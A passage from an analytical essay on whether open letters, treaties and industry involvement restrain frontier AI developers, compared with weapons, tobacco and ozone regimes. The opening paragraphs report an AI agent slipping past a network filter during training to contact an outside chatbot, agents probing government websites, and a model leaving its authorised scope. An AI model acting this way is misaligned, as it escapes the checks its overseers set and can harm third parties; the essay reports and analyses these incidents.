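The September pause at OpenAI was broader. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent got past a network filter during a training run on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI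 said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Soon afterwards, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

The timing alone does not rule out outside influence. On 4 September, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI asked the laboratories to agree immediately on a joint framework for pacing. On 21 September, four days before news of OpenAI's broad pause, the group of national leaders called for control of frontier models. But the August halts and Anthropic's halt came before both appeals. A letter from about 400 scientists who wanted to contain models with strong hacking skills came in October, after all of these pauses had begun.

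The scope of a company's pause is better evidence of its cause than the timing. OpenAI's September pause covered models using tools, and its agents had used tools to escape. A company answering the 2023 letter would have stopped training larger models whether or not they used tools, and one answering the superintelligence statement would have waited for scientific consensus and public support. OpenAI set itself neither condition. An essay OpenAI published in 2026 promises that the company will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but OpenAI would decide when that is needed.

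The firms' own accounts are not neutral, because a company would rather take credit for its caution than admit that it gave in to pressure. Public anger after a break-in may also make managers more cautious than the break-in alone would. Outsiders also supplied some of the information. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers, but it was reporting a crime rather than asking for a moratorium.

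### Do such calls work indirectly?

Tegmark told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected the 2023 letter to bring an immediate pause. He wanted to make it respectable to ask whether AI development should slow down, and he credited the letter with starting that conversation and leading to hearings in the US Senate. In 2025 he said he hoped to stigmatise the race to superintelligence until the American government stepped in. On this account, the firms' refusal matters little because the letters are really meant for voters, employees and legislators.

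To show that a letter changed public opinion, a pollster would have to ask the same question before and after it, and preferably compare people who had heard of it with similar people who had not. Tegmark cited a poll from September 2023 in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, but he gave no earlier figure. ChatGPT had been available for only four months when the letter appeared, so people had other reasons to start worrying. The institute's 2025 poll found that 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe, but it came out on the same day as the superintelligence statement, so it can't measure the statement's effect. Tegmark also exaggerated the poll's finding that only 5 per cent favoured the current unregulated development. He claimed that 95 per cent "don't want a race to superintelligence", although someone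 might want both regulation and a race.

Outsiders have a better chance of influencing a laboratory through its staff, since it can't easily replace its best researchers. It would be good evidence of such influence if employees said that an outside appeal led them to refuse a project or resign, and the company then changed what it did. The signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" show that many employees are worried, but not that campaigners caused the worry. Seventy signatories left public comments, which a researcher could search for references to the earlier letters. Alberto credits the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, with bringing safety worries into the mainstream, but Coxon, like the signatories, was an insider.

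Thezvi quotes Amodei as saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. The mechanism is believable, but this is one executive's recollection, and he has an interest in the story. It also depends on a rival laboratory that already does what the recruits want and can hire them, which an outside campaign cannot do.

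The companies' public language has changed. Altman criticised the pause letter in 2023, but by September 2026 he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". OpenAI now says of fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people, that "We should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely." That is close to the first condition of the superintelligence statement. But OpenAI also says this isn't happening yet, and it still wants to build automated AI researchers that work under human supervision. In September, Fortune (2026) described the company as pursuing self-improving AI while warning about its dangers. OpenAI might well have adopted this language after the summer's break-ins even without any earlier campaign.

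Evidence that an appeal led to legislation would be drafts, hearing transcripts or votes that lawmakers trace to it. The Sanders bill comes closest, since it would ban what the superintelligence statement sought to prohibit. It came eleven months after the statement but only ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and Congress has not passed it. The 2023 letter can hardly have led to Europe's AI Act, because the Council had settled its position on the act three months before the letter.

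The Future of Life Institute now relies less on the firms' consent. In 2023 it asked the firms to stop and mentioned governments as a fallback. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) calls directly on governments to license developers, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt work on self-improving AI and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. Two days earlier, the American president had rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

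## What happened when states banned weapons without the main producers?

A weapons treaty, unlike a petition, has legal force, but only for the states that join it. Large groups of states have banned anti-personnel landmines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017), but the United States, Russia and China have joined none of the three treaties. Arms manufacturers in those countries are outside the bans, as a frontier AI developer would be if its home state rejected a ban on AI capabilities, and there is a much longer record of how they behave. A few of them stopped making the banned weapons, though they rarely gave the treaty as the reason.

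### How the cluster munition ban reached firms abroad

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives over a wide area. Many of these fail to explode on landing and can kill people years later. The Convention on Cluster Munitions forbids its parties to use, make, transfer or stockpile these weapons. It has 112 parties, and there is no confirmed case of any of them using the weapon since 2008, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026). According to Mines Action Canada's (2026) summary of the campaigners' yearly Cluster Munition Monitor, 42 parties have destroyed all the stocks they declared, a total of 1.49 million munitions.

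Eighteen countries have stopped producing cluster munitions, and UN News (2025) notes that all of them except Argentina are now parties to the treaty banning them. The treaty may have persuaded them to stop, or they may have joined because they no longer wanted the weapons. None of the remaining producers has joined. The 2026 Monitor lists 18 states that make cluster munitions or reserve the right to, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel.

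The convention could still affect companies in those states through their investors. It forbids parties to assist anyone in making cluster munitions, and some parties take "assist" to include investing. A party can therefore forbid its banks and pension funds to own shares in an American manufacturer. By 2017 ten states had passed such laws and thirty more had said they read the convention this way, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production*. The same campaign counted 88 financial institutions with policies against investing in the producers.

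Exclusion can hurt a manufacturer because investors can't buy shares in its helicopters without also buying shares in its bombs. A minor product can therefore drive investors away from the whole company. Suppose a company has borrowed $10 billion and exclusions raise its interest rate by a tenth of a percentage point. It then pays $10 million more a year. It should drop cluster bombs if they earn $5 million a year, but not a missile contract that earns $500 million.

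Companies can also lose orders. Each state that joins a ban stops being a possible customer, and governments that stay out may become less willing to buy the weapon or to let their companies export it.

### Why Textron stopped

The American company Textron made the CBU-105 Sensor Fuzed Weapon, the last cluster munition in production in the United States. On 30 August 2016 it announced that it would end production by March 2017. In its filing with the American financial regulator, Textron cited "reduced orders" and the difficulty of getting export approvals in the "current political environment", as quoted in *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production* (Abramson and Jensen, 2016). Inside Defense reported from the same filing that Textron had relied on foreign buyers. Such sales needed permission from both the administration and Congress.

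The convention isn't mentioned in either reason. In Business Standard's *Last US cluster bomb maker to cease production*, a Textron spokesman defended the product as "smart, reliable", which suggests the company had not come to regard the weapon as illegitimate.

Treaty law had little to do with why the orders had stopped. The American government had budgeted no new money for the weapon since 2007. Textron's foreign customers were India, Oman, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates, none of which had joined the convention, so all could still lawfully buy the weapon.

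The political trouble came from Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition began air strikes in March 2015. Human Rights Watch researchers found parts of CBU-105s there that had failed to disperse or explode. Since 2008 American policy had allowed exports only of cluster munitions with a failure rate below 1 per cent, and the CBU-105 was the only one that the government said met the standard. In May 2016 news broke that the Obama administration had suspended transfers to Saudi Arabia. In June the House of Representatives rejected a firmer ban by 216 votes to 204. Textron also faced pressure in Providence, Rhode Island, where it has its headquarters. Human Rights Watch's *Statement during Open Society Foundations event end US cluster bombs* (2016) describes how a reporter there began asking the company about Yemen and how his articles drew in Quaker activists.

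Campaigners attribute Textron's decision to a growing international stigma and to their own work with investors, but the investment figures don't support the second explanation very well. Stop Explosive Investments' *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions* reports that 49 financial institutions still had about $12.4 billion invested in Textron in 2016, so the company was not short of capital. Some investors may have complained privately, but nothing in the filing suggests that they forced the decision.

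The treaty probably had more influence through American policy. The United States adopted the 1 per cent rule in the year of the convention, as an alternative to signing it, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026). The rule favoured Textron at first, because only its weapon qualified. After the bombing in Yemen, critics could point out that the weapon appeared to have failed the rule's test. Without the convention, people would still have objected to the deaths of Yemeni civilians, but they might have paid less attention to the type of bomb.

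Even so, Textron stopped production only after its home government had stopped buying the weapon and begun blocking exports, which left the company with little profit to give up. Leaving still cost Textron money. Defense Daily's *Textron to take restructuring charge stop production of sensor fuzed weapon* reported charges of $110 million to $140 million, due in large part to the closure. Orbital ATK, which made a key component and had no buyer for it except Textron, ended its production as well.

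### A shell that changed manufacturers

The Israeli company Elbit Systems is a better example of investor pressure, because it gave up a product that had a likely buyer. When Elbit acquired IMI Systems in 2018, the American military was already testing IMI's new M999 cluster shell. Israel had not joined the convention, but according to The Intercept, investors in countries that had joined objected, and Elbit cancelled the shell and promised to make no cluster weapons.

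The M999 shell survived Elbit's withdrawal. In the same year, Israel's government set up Tomer, a state-owned company with no such restriction and no private shareholders to lose. The US Army adopted the shell under the name XM1208, and in September 2025 the Pentagon signed a three-year, $210 million contract with Tomer, worth more than the company's entire sales in 2025. Elbit may not have withdrawn completely, since a US Army publication from 2024 lists it as a production partner for the shell. Elbit did not immediately respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

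The United States may soon make cluster munitions again. Truthout's *Human rights groups call on Congress to stop purchase* reports that the Army has asked for bids from contractors who could build at least 30,000 of the shells a year in the United States. If a company takes the contract, Textron's exit will have stopped American production for about a decade.

Parties may also find it hard to control their own companies. Handicap International's *Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the American government told Congress of a plan to move almost 50,000 cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine through Turkish, Bulgarian and American firms. Bulgaria is a party, so it has a duty to stop the Bulgarian firm. Only 33 of the 112 parties have passed a law specifically to carry out the convention, and another 42 consider their existing laws sufficient. In the other 37, a company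 might have no national rule to obey.

### Nuclear weapons and their investors

None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in 2021. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) and the Dutch peace organisation PAX have tried to put financial pressure on the companies that build the weapons. The Don't Bank on the Bomb report *Moving away from mass destruction* profiles 109 banks, pension funds and other institutions with public policies on excluding nuclear weapon producers, and assesses how far each policy goes.

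Many more institutions finance the producers. *Investing in the Arms Race*, the 2026 report from the Don't Bank on the Bomb campaign, found 301 institutions with significant ties to at least one of 25 companies between January 2023 and September 2025. They held over $709 billion in shares and bonds, and lent or underwrote almost $300 billion more. The holdings were worth over $195 billion more than in the previous analysis, although some of the increase may reflect higher share prices rather than new purchases.

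Muñoz, in *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry*, reported for ICAN that the number of exposed institutions had fallen by a quarter since the treaty took effect, to 260. NTI's *Risky Business* describes a smaller fall, from 287 to 260 (about 9 per cent), probably because it starts from a later year. The number has since risen to 301, more than reversing the smaller fall. In its text in Beyond Nuclear's *New Don’t Bank on the Bomb*, ICAN blames the rise on record military spending and a coordinated effort by arms manufacturers and officials, including former NATO leaders, to bring private money into the industry.

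No producer is known to have given up nuclear work because of the treaty. BAE Systems, Lockheed Martin, RTX and others hold contracts worth billions of dollars, usually with governments that do not intend to disarm. A company needs no export licence to sell to its own government, and the work is too valuable to give up for slightly cheaper loans. When divestment works, the product seems to be one that the company can easily drop.

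### Does stigma survive a security threat?

The landmine treaty attracted the most members of the three, with 166 parties by December 2025. Five states then became the first to leave it. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice in June 2025, Finland in July and Poland in August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025), and each left six months later. All five are on or near Russia's border and cited the security situation in their region. Lithuania had also become the first state to leave the cluster munition convention, in March 2025.

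Countries that left the landmine ban treaty are now preparing to produce mines. Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million from Polish manufacturers, and its officials have mentioned exporting some to allies, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Finland plans to start making a million in 2028. Polish production could begin as early as the end of 2026, according to the Landmine Monitor, the campaign's annual report, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*. Until they withdrew, these governments had a duty to stop their companies from making the mines they now plan to buy.

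Ukraine has stayed in the treaty but tried to suspend it during the war, which the Monitor considers unlawful. It uses and makes anti-personnel mines, some of them 3D-printed. The treaty's exit clause may have encouraged Ukraine's neighbours to leave early. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but not while the departing state is at war, so a government that expects an invasion has to leave before it starts.

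Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use and production to the 6,929 deaths and injuries from mines and other explosive remnants in 2025, the highest total since 2020. The five withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty can't have caused many of these casualties. Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) places half of them in Myanmar and Syria, which have never been parties to the treaty.

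Some of the restraint that campaigners associate with the treaty also predates it. According to Landmine Monitor (2025), the United States broke a 32-year moratorium on exporting anti-personnel mines when it sent them to Ukraine in 2024. The moratorium therefore began in 1992, five years before states adopted the treaty, so the treaty may have helped to keep it in place but cannot have started it.

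The stigma against mines sometimes holds even in states under threat. Norway borders Russia and remains a party to the mine ban treaty, and Lebanon joined during a conflict. The treaty still has 162 members, but most face no enemy against whom they would want to lay mines, so their membership is weak evidence of how they would behave if they did. Among the states that felt most threatened by Russia, the taboo lasted about three years after the invasion of Ukraine. Opposition among non-parties has hardened too. In December 2025 the United States voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the cluster munition convention. Only Russia also voted against it, while 138 states voted in favour, including 25 non-parties.

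The record suggests that stigma works best against weapons that governments don't much need. It can then turn a weak preference against a weapon into a settled policy, and the companies that make it lose their customers. Governments start buying again when they come to believe that their survival may depend on the weapon.

### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

Autonomous weapons are usually described as weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. States have discussed them for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon. The CCW decides by consensus, and its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China and Israel. A ban adopted there would therefore have the main developers' agreement, but any one state can block a proposal.

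The consensus rule weakened the talks long before anyone could vote on a treaty. In 2023, states gave an expert group a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "by consensus" and "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The group therefore couldn't outvote a reluctant member or decide that the result should be binding.

States couldn't agree on a definition of autonomous weapons either. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that Russia and Türkiye wanted a definition before any discussion of rules, while most states thought a working description was enough. Support grew for a two-tier system that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest, but states disagreed about which ones to prohibit. New Zealand and Pakistan were among those that wanted to let the weapons target only objects,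 not people. Germany, Israel and the United Kingdom opposed categorical limits, arguing that legality depends on context.

The group did adopt a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, with a set of elements for a possible instrument. American and Russian delegates had first deleted or diluted provisions with wide support, according to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. (Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that advocates for a treaty.)

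In October Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed turning those elements into a sixth protocol. Under their proposal, an expert group would have negotiated for 25 days in three sessions in 2027 and delivered a draft to the CCW's annual meeting later that year. They left the prohibitions themselves to be negotiated. Løvold expected the United States and Russia to push for voluntary measures and consensus decisions, and to oppose a firm deadline.

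On 21 November, after talks that ran through the night, the CCW's review conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*). The experts may recommend what legal form the accord should take, including a binding protocol (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). UN Secretary-General Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

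Nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules in Geneva, while the United States, Israel and Russia objected, according to Mother Jones. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had backed a resolution that called for negotiations. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russia's objections about procedure led to several formal meetings being cancelled that week. Under majority voting, the seven states might well have won.

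### Negotiating outside the CCW

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could still negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Supporters of the landmine ban moved their negotiations out of the CCW in 1996, after it had produced only partial restrictions, and had a treaty ready for signature fourteen months later. Supporters of the cluster munition ban did much the same in 2007 and 2008. The UN General Assembly can also open negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear ban. After earlier CCW talks failed in 2021, Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* described the idea of an agreement among willing states that would then put pressure on the others.

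Such a treaty could be strict, because it would not have to satisfy the United States or Russia. It would bind the armed forces and manufacturers of its parties, some of which make drones. It could also discourage investors, and give officials and engineers in non-party states an argument against particular projects. Palayer and Bruun note that the General Assembly is also attractive because states can raise ethics, human rights and the danger of proliferation there, as well as the law of war.

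The argument against such a treaty is that it would leave out the states that matter most. An American company that builds autonomous drones for the Pentagon is more like a nuclear contractor than like Textron, because its main customer is its own government and it doesn't need a foreign market or an export licence. States near Russia might also refuse to join. Mother Jones reports that many drones in the war in Ukraine already have AI that takes over for the last 500 metres of an attack. A government preparing for a similar war will not want to give that up. The ban might also be harder to define than a ban on mines, since a mine is a distinct object but autonomy may be only a setting in a drone's software.

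Several states insist that the CCW is the right forum, and it has produced a ban that the major powers accepted. In 1995 it banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all joined that protocol later. But none of the three valued such lasers very highly, and they value autonomous weapons a great deal, so two more years of consensus talks seem likely to produce either a weak text or none. A treaty made outside the CCW would offer stronger rules for the states that already want them, but it is unlikely to change what American, Russian or Chinese manufacturers do in the near future. The CCW could continue alongside such a treaty, as it did after the landmine ban, and its own rules on mines still bind several countries that rejected that stricter treaty.

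### AI companies' own limits on weapons work

While states were talking, some AI companies set limits for themselves. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew its contract and published principles that included a promise not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. No treaty or law required this. The pressure came from staff the company needed, and the Maven contract was small compared with its advertising business.

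Google removed the promise in February 2025. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the revised principles by citing a global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead. Poland and the Baltic states gave a similar reason for leaving the landmine treaty that year, though they faced an army across the border. Google also had much more to gain from government customers than in 2018. A company can withdraw its own promise at once, without the six months' notice that the landmine treaty requires. Maven had continued with other contractors, including Palantir.

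In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over limits that the company wanted to keep on its AI model, Claude, which was already in use on classified military networks. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon gave the company until the end of February to allow all lawful uses, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, a label normally applied to companies linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

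Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons on practical rather than moral grounds. Amodei said that today's models were too unreliable for such weapons, but that the weapons might one day be important for national defence. The company also did not object to military work in general. Mother Jones names Claude among the AI tools that the Pentagon has used in the war against Iran.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the president's order. It said the agreement included similar limits, but a government that loses one supplier over a restriction and finds another the same day has little reason to accept strict terms from either. Israel similarly found another supplier, Tomer, for the shell that Elbit had dropped.

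Textron stopped making its weapon when its home state, the United States, no longer wanted to buy it or let others buy it. In Anthropic's case, the United States wanted the product and punished the company for restricting its use. A binding treaty could have changed that dispute only if the United States had joined it. The Pentagon asked to use the product for every lawful purpose, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons in American law would have excluded those weapons from the request.

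## Does leaving industry out weaken a ban?

Anthropic wrote its own limits on military use, but governments write most bans and have to decide how much say to give the companies that must comply.

There are good reasons to give AI firms some say in a ban. A developer's engineers know which properties of a system an inspector could measure and which rules a competitor could easily get round. Inspectors need the company to let them in and explain what they are looking at. A large industry can also persuade its home legislature not to ratify a treaty, so its support may be worth a few concessions.

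However, companies can use the same knowledge to weaken a ban. They can ask for an exemption that sounds technical, call for another study before anyone acts, or suggest a definition that narrowly excludes their own product. Officials with few engineers of their own may not notice that these proposals would weaken the ban.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans a whole class of weapons and sends inspectors into private factories. These inspections are necessary because many of the ingredients also have ordinary uses. American, European and Japanese trade associations advised the negotiators during the 1980s, and the industry publicly backed a ban at a conference in Canberra in 1989. Governments also held trial inspections at working plants, which let companies point out where a visitor might learn trade secrets unrelated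 to weapons.

The final rules reflect that advice. They sort chemicals into three lists by danger and commercial use, and a plant has to declare its production of most of these chemicals only above a set amount. A state can also demand a "challenge" inspection of a suspicious site in another state. The site's managers may cover equipment and log off computers, but they must try to answer the inspectors' concerns in some other way.

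The American chemical industry also helped get the treaty ratified. The treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that don't join, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade body, estimated that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in sales. The association lobbied for ratification, and in April 1997 the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, with 67 needed.

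It is harder to tell how much the chemical industry's cooperation weakened the Chemical Weapons Convention. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years, and the protections for secrets may be one reason. But governments wanted those protections for their military sites too, and in 1991 the United States dropped its demand for inspections anywhere at any time. Congress weakened the system further in 1998 by allowing the president to refuse an inspection on security grounds and barring inspectors from taking samples out of the country.

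The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. From 1995 its parties negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations, routine visits and investigations of suspected breaches. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The talks required consensus, so they collapsed.

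American drug companies had opposed the routine visits, which put their trade secrets at risk in a way that chemical companies could mostly avoid. An inspector at a chemical plant can use an instrument set to report only the listed chemicals. But a drug company's secret may be the microbe it grows, and anyone who leaves with a small sample could copy the product.

Industry's stance probably explains less of the germ weapons protocol's failure in 2001 than of the Senate's approval of the chemical weapons treaty in 1997. The administration of George W. Bush also wanted to keep visitors away from American research on defence against germ weapons, and it doubted that inspectors could tell a weapons programme from a vaccine plant. This doubt was reasonable because the same fermenter can serve both and a few vials are enough to restart production. The administration might well have rejected the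 protocol even if the drug companies had supported it. The chemical treaty had much stronger political support. The president's father had presented an American draft of it in 1984 as vice-president.

Both the chemical and drug industries had access to their governments, though the chemical and biological weapons treaties are often compared as if only one industry took part. Chemical companies didn't want to sell nerve gas, so they had little to lose from a ban and could concentrate on making inspections bearable. Drug companies didn't want to sell germ weapons either, but they expected inspections to be expensive. A frontier AI developer facing a capability ban would have more to lose than either, because the ban could take away its main product.

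### Tobacco companies and Article 5.3

Cigarette companies have as much to lose, and governments have tried to keep them out of tobacco policymaking. The World Health Organization's (WHO) Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, which states adopted in 2003, has more than 180 parties. Article 5.3 requires them to protect their health policies on tobacco from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary, to make those meetings public, and to refuse partnerships and voluntary codes. The parties had reason to be suspicious, because a WHO inquiry using documents from American lawsuits had concluded in 2000 that the companies had worked for years to undermine the organisation's tobacco programmes.

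The evidence on whether this works is disappointing. In *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making?*, Fooks, Smith and colleagues (2017) found that governments had implemented the guidelines only partly and often weakly. The Philippines, for example, restricted officials' contact with tobacco companies in 2010, but a 2003 law had already given the industry a seat on the committee that oversees tobacco control.

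*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control on global cigarette consumption* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) compares consumption after 2003 with a projection from earlier decades and finds no significant change in the global rate of decline. Consumption fell faster than projected in rich countries and rose above the projection in poorer ones. These results can't show how much Article 5.3 contributed, because the convention also covers taxes, advertising and smoke-free places. A better test would compare countries that adopted strict rules on contact with the tobacco industry to similar countries that did not, before and after the change.

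Excluding tobacco companies is practical because officials can check a tax payment, a warning label or a smoke-free bar without the industry's help. Tracking packets to catch smugglers takes more technology. Philip Morris developed a tracking system called Codentify, which the industry offered to governments. A 2012 protocol on illicit trade forbids its parties to delegate their duties to the industry, so they have to control the tracking themselves. A regulator would find it much harder to examine a frontier model without the developer's help, because the developer controls access to it.

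### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best example of an industry that changed sides. The American company DuPont, the largest producer of the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, resisted regulation for years, as did other producers. In 1986 DuPont and the main American industry group accepted the idea of international limits, and the protocol that followed required rich countries to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the century. In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman was still telling senators that the science did not justify a drastic cut. Later that month, after a panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was thinning, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs.

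The science mattered, but giving up CFCs also cost DuPont little, since they made up about 2 per cent of its sales and it could hope to sell more expensive substitutes after a ban. American producers also expected their own government to act if other countries did not, and they preferred a treaty that would bind their European competitors as well. An AI developer might support a ban for similar reasons if it could sell a permitted alternative. It could conceivably sell an image generator with good safeguards, but it would have no obvious substitute to sell if superintelligence were banned.

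Trade rules gave countries another reason to join the Montreal Protocol. Parties had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and exporting to them in 1993, with later restrictions on products such as refrigerators. South Korea, a large exporter of such goods, joined in 1992. China and India joined at about the same time, after rich countries had agreed to pay for poorer ones to replace CFCs, so the trade rules were not the only reason countries joined. Every UN member eventually did.

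Industry experts sit with academics and officials on the Montreal Protocol's technical panel and its committees, which report on whether substitutes exist, how well they work and what they cost. The experts serve as individuals, and only governments vote on what to phase out and when. An engineer from a refrigerator company could therefore tell the parties that a substitute was ready, and the parties could bring the deadline forward, as they did in 1990 and 1992.

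The arrangement's exemptions were a weak point. Rich countries were supposed to stop using the pesticide methyl bromide in 2005, except where farmers had no practical alternative. American growers argued that they often had none, and that year the United States obtained exemptions for more than a third of the amount it had used in 1991. The exempted amounts fell in later years. The growers had no vote, but their technical arguments about alternatives delayed much of the ban.

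### Lobbying over the AI Act

Companies that make AI models have lobbied in much the same way. In a 2022 paper sent to EU officials, which *Time* magazine published the next year, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its general-purpose model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. The European Parliament later passed a version of the AI Act that did not classify general-purpose models as high-risk by default. OpenAI got what it had asked for, but Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments, and some legislators may have agreed for their own reasons.

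Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations. That November, after lobbying by the French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha, the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the models behind chatbots. But the final Act includes binding duties for such models, with stricter ones for the most capable.

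This lobbying mostly concerned those duties. Governments did more than companies to weaken the best-known prohibition. In June 2023 the Parliament voted for a ban without exceptions on live facial recognition in public places, and member states then negotiated exceptions for their police. Excluding firms from the talks would not have prevented those exceptions.

Close consultation can also favour the largest companies over their smaller competitors. In August 2026 the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading firms about regulating frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy.

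### What AI companies have signed

If including firms produced stronger limits, the texts they have signed should contain some. The first large set was the eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from 15 companies in 2023, with Apple joining in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights from theft and label AI-generated images and sound, but none of the commitments ruled out building a particular capability.

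Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging about 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Companies got credit only for what they had published, so some may do more than their scores show, especially on security.

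The highest scores are not very impressive either. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling images and sound, but half of them had little to do because they made no models that produce either. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps to promote the models. The first companies to sign scored 69 per cent on average, against 45 per cent for the second group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices were closer to the commitments. If so, much of the apparent compliance would have happened without the commitments.

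Companies came closer to accepting a ban in May 2024, when 20 firms at a summit in Seoul promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has reached them. Eight of the 20 had not published the safety frameworks they had promised. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the other 12 companies' frameworks and found the wording so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept its promises.

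The White House accord of September 2026 is less demanding. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former official of the American committee that screens foreign investments, notes that the six companies say they "believe" each company "should" adopt four layers of controls, and use the word "will" only where they agree to meet regularly. The official considers the accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments. This reading may slightly understate the accord, since Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes a later line in which "each of our companies are committed to doing this". But as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the accord provides for no common auditor appointed by the government and no standard method of testing, so two companies could choose different auditors and tests and both claim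 to have complied.

### The Paris Call

Governments and AI developers both signed the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, but published lists of the signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), four civil-society groups and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The call was open to new signatures, which probably explains the extra countries. Some reports give the number of companies as seven, which may refer to the meeting itself, since ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad*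 (2026) reports that executives of seven firms took part.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attended, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc notes. Of the six companies behind the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI are on the Paris lists.

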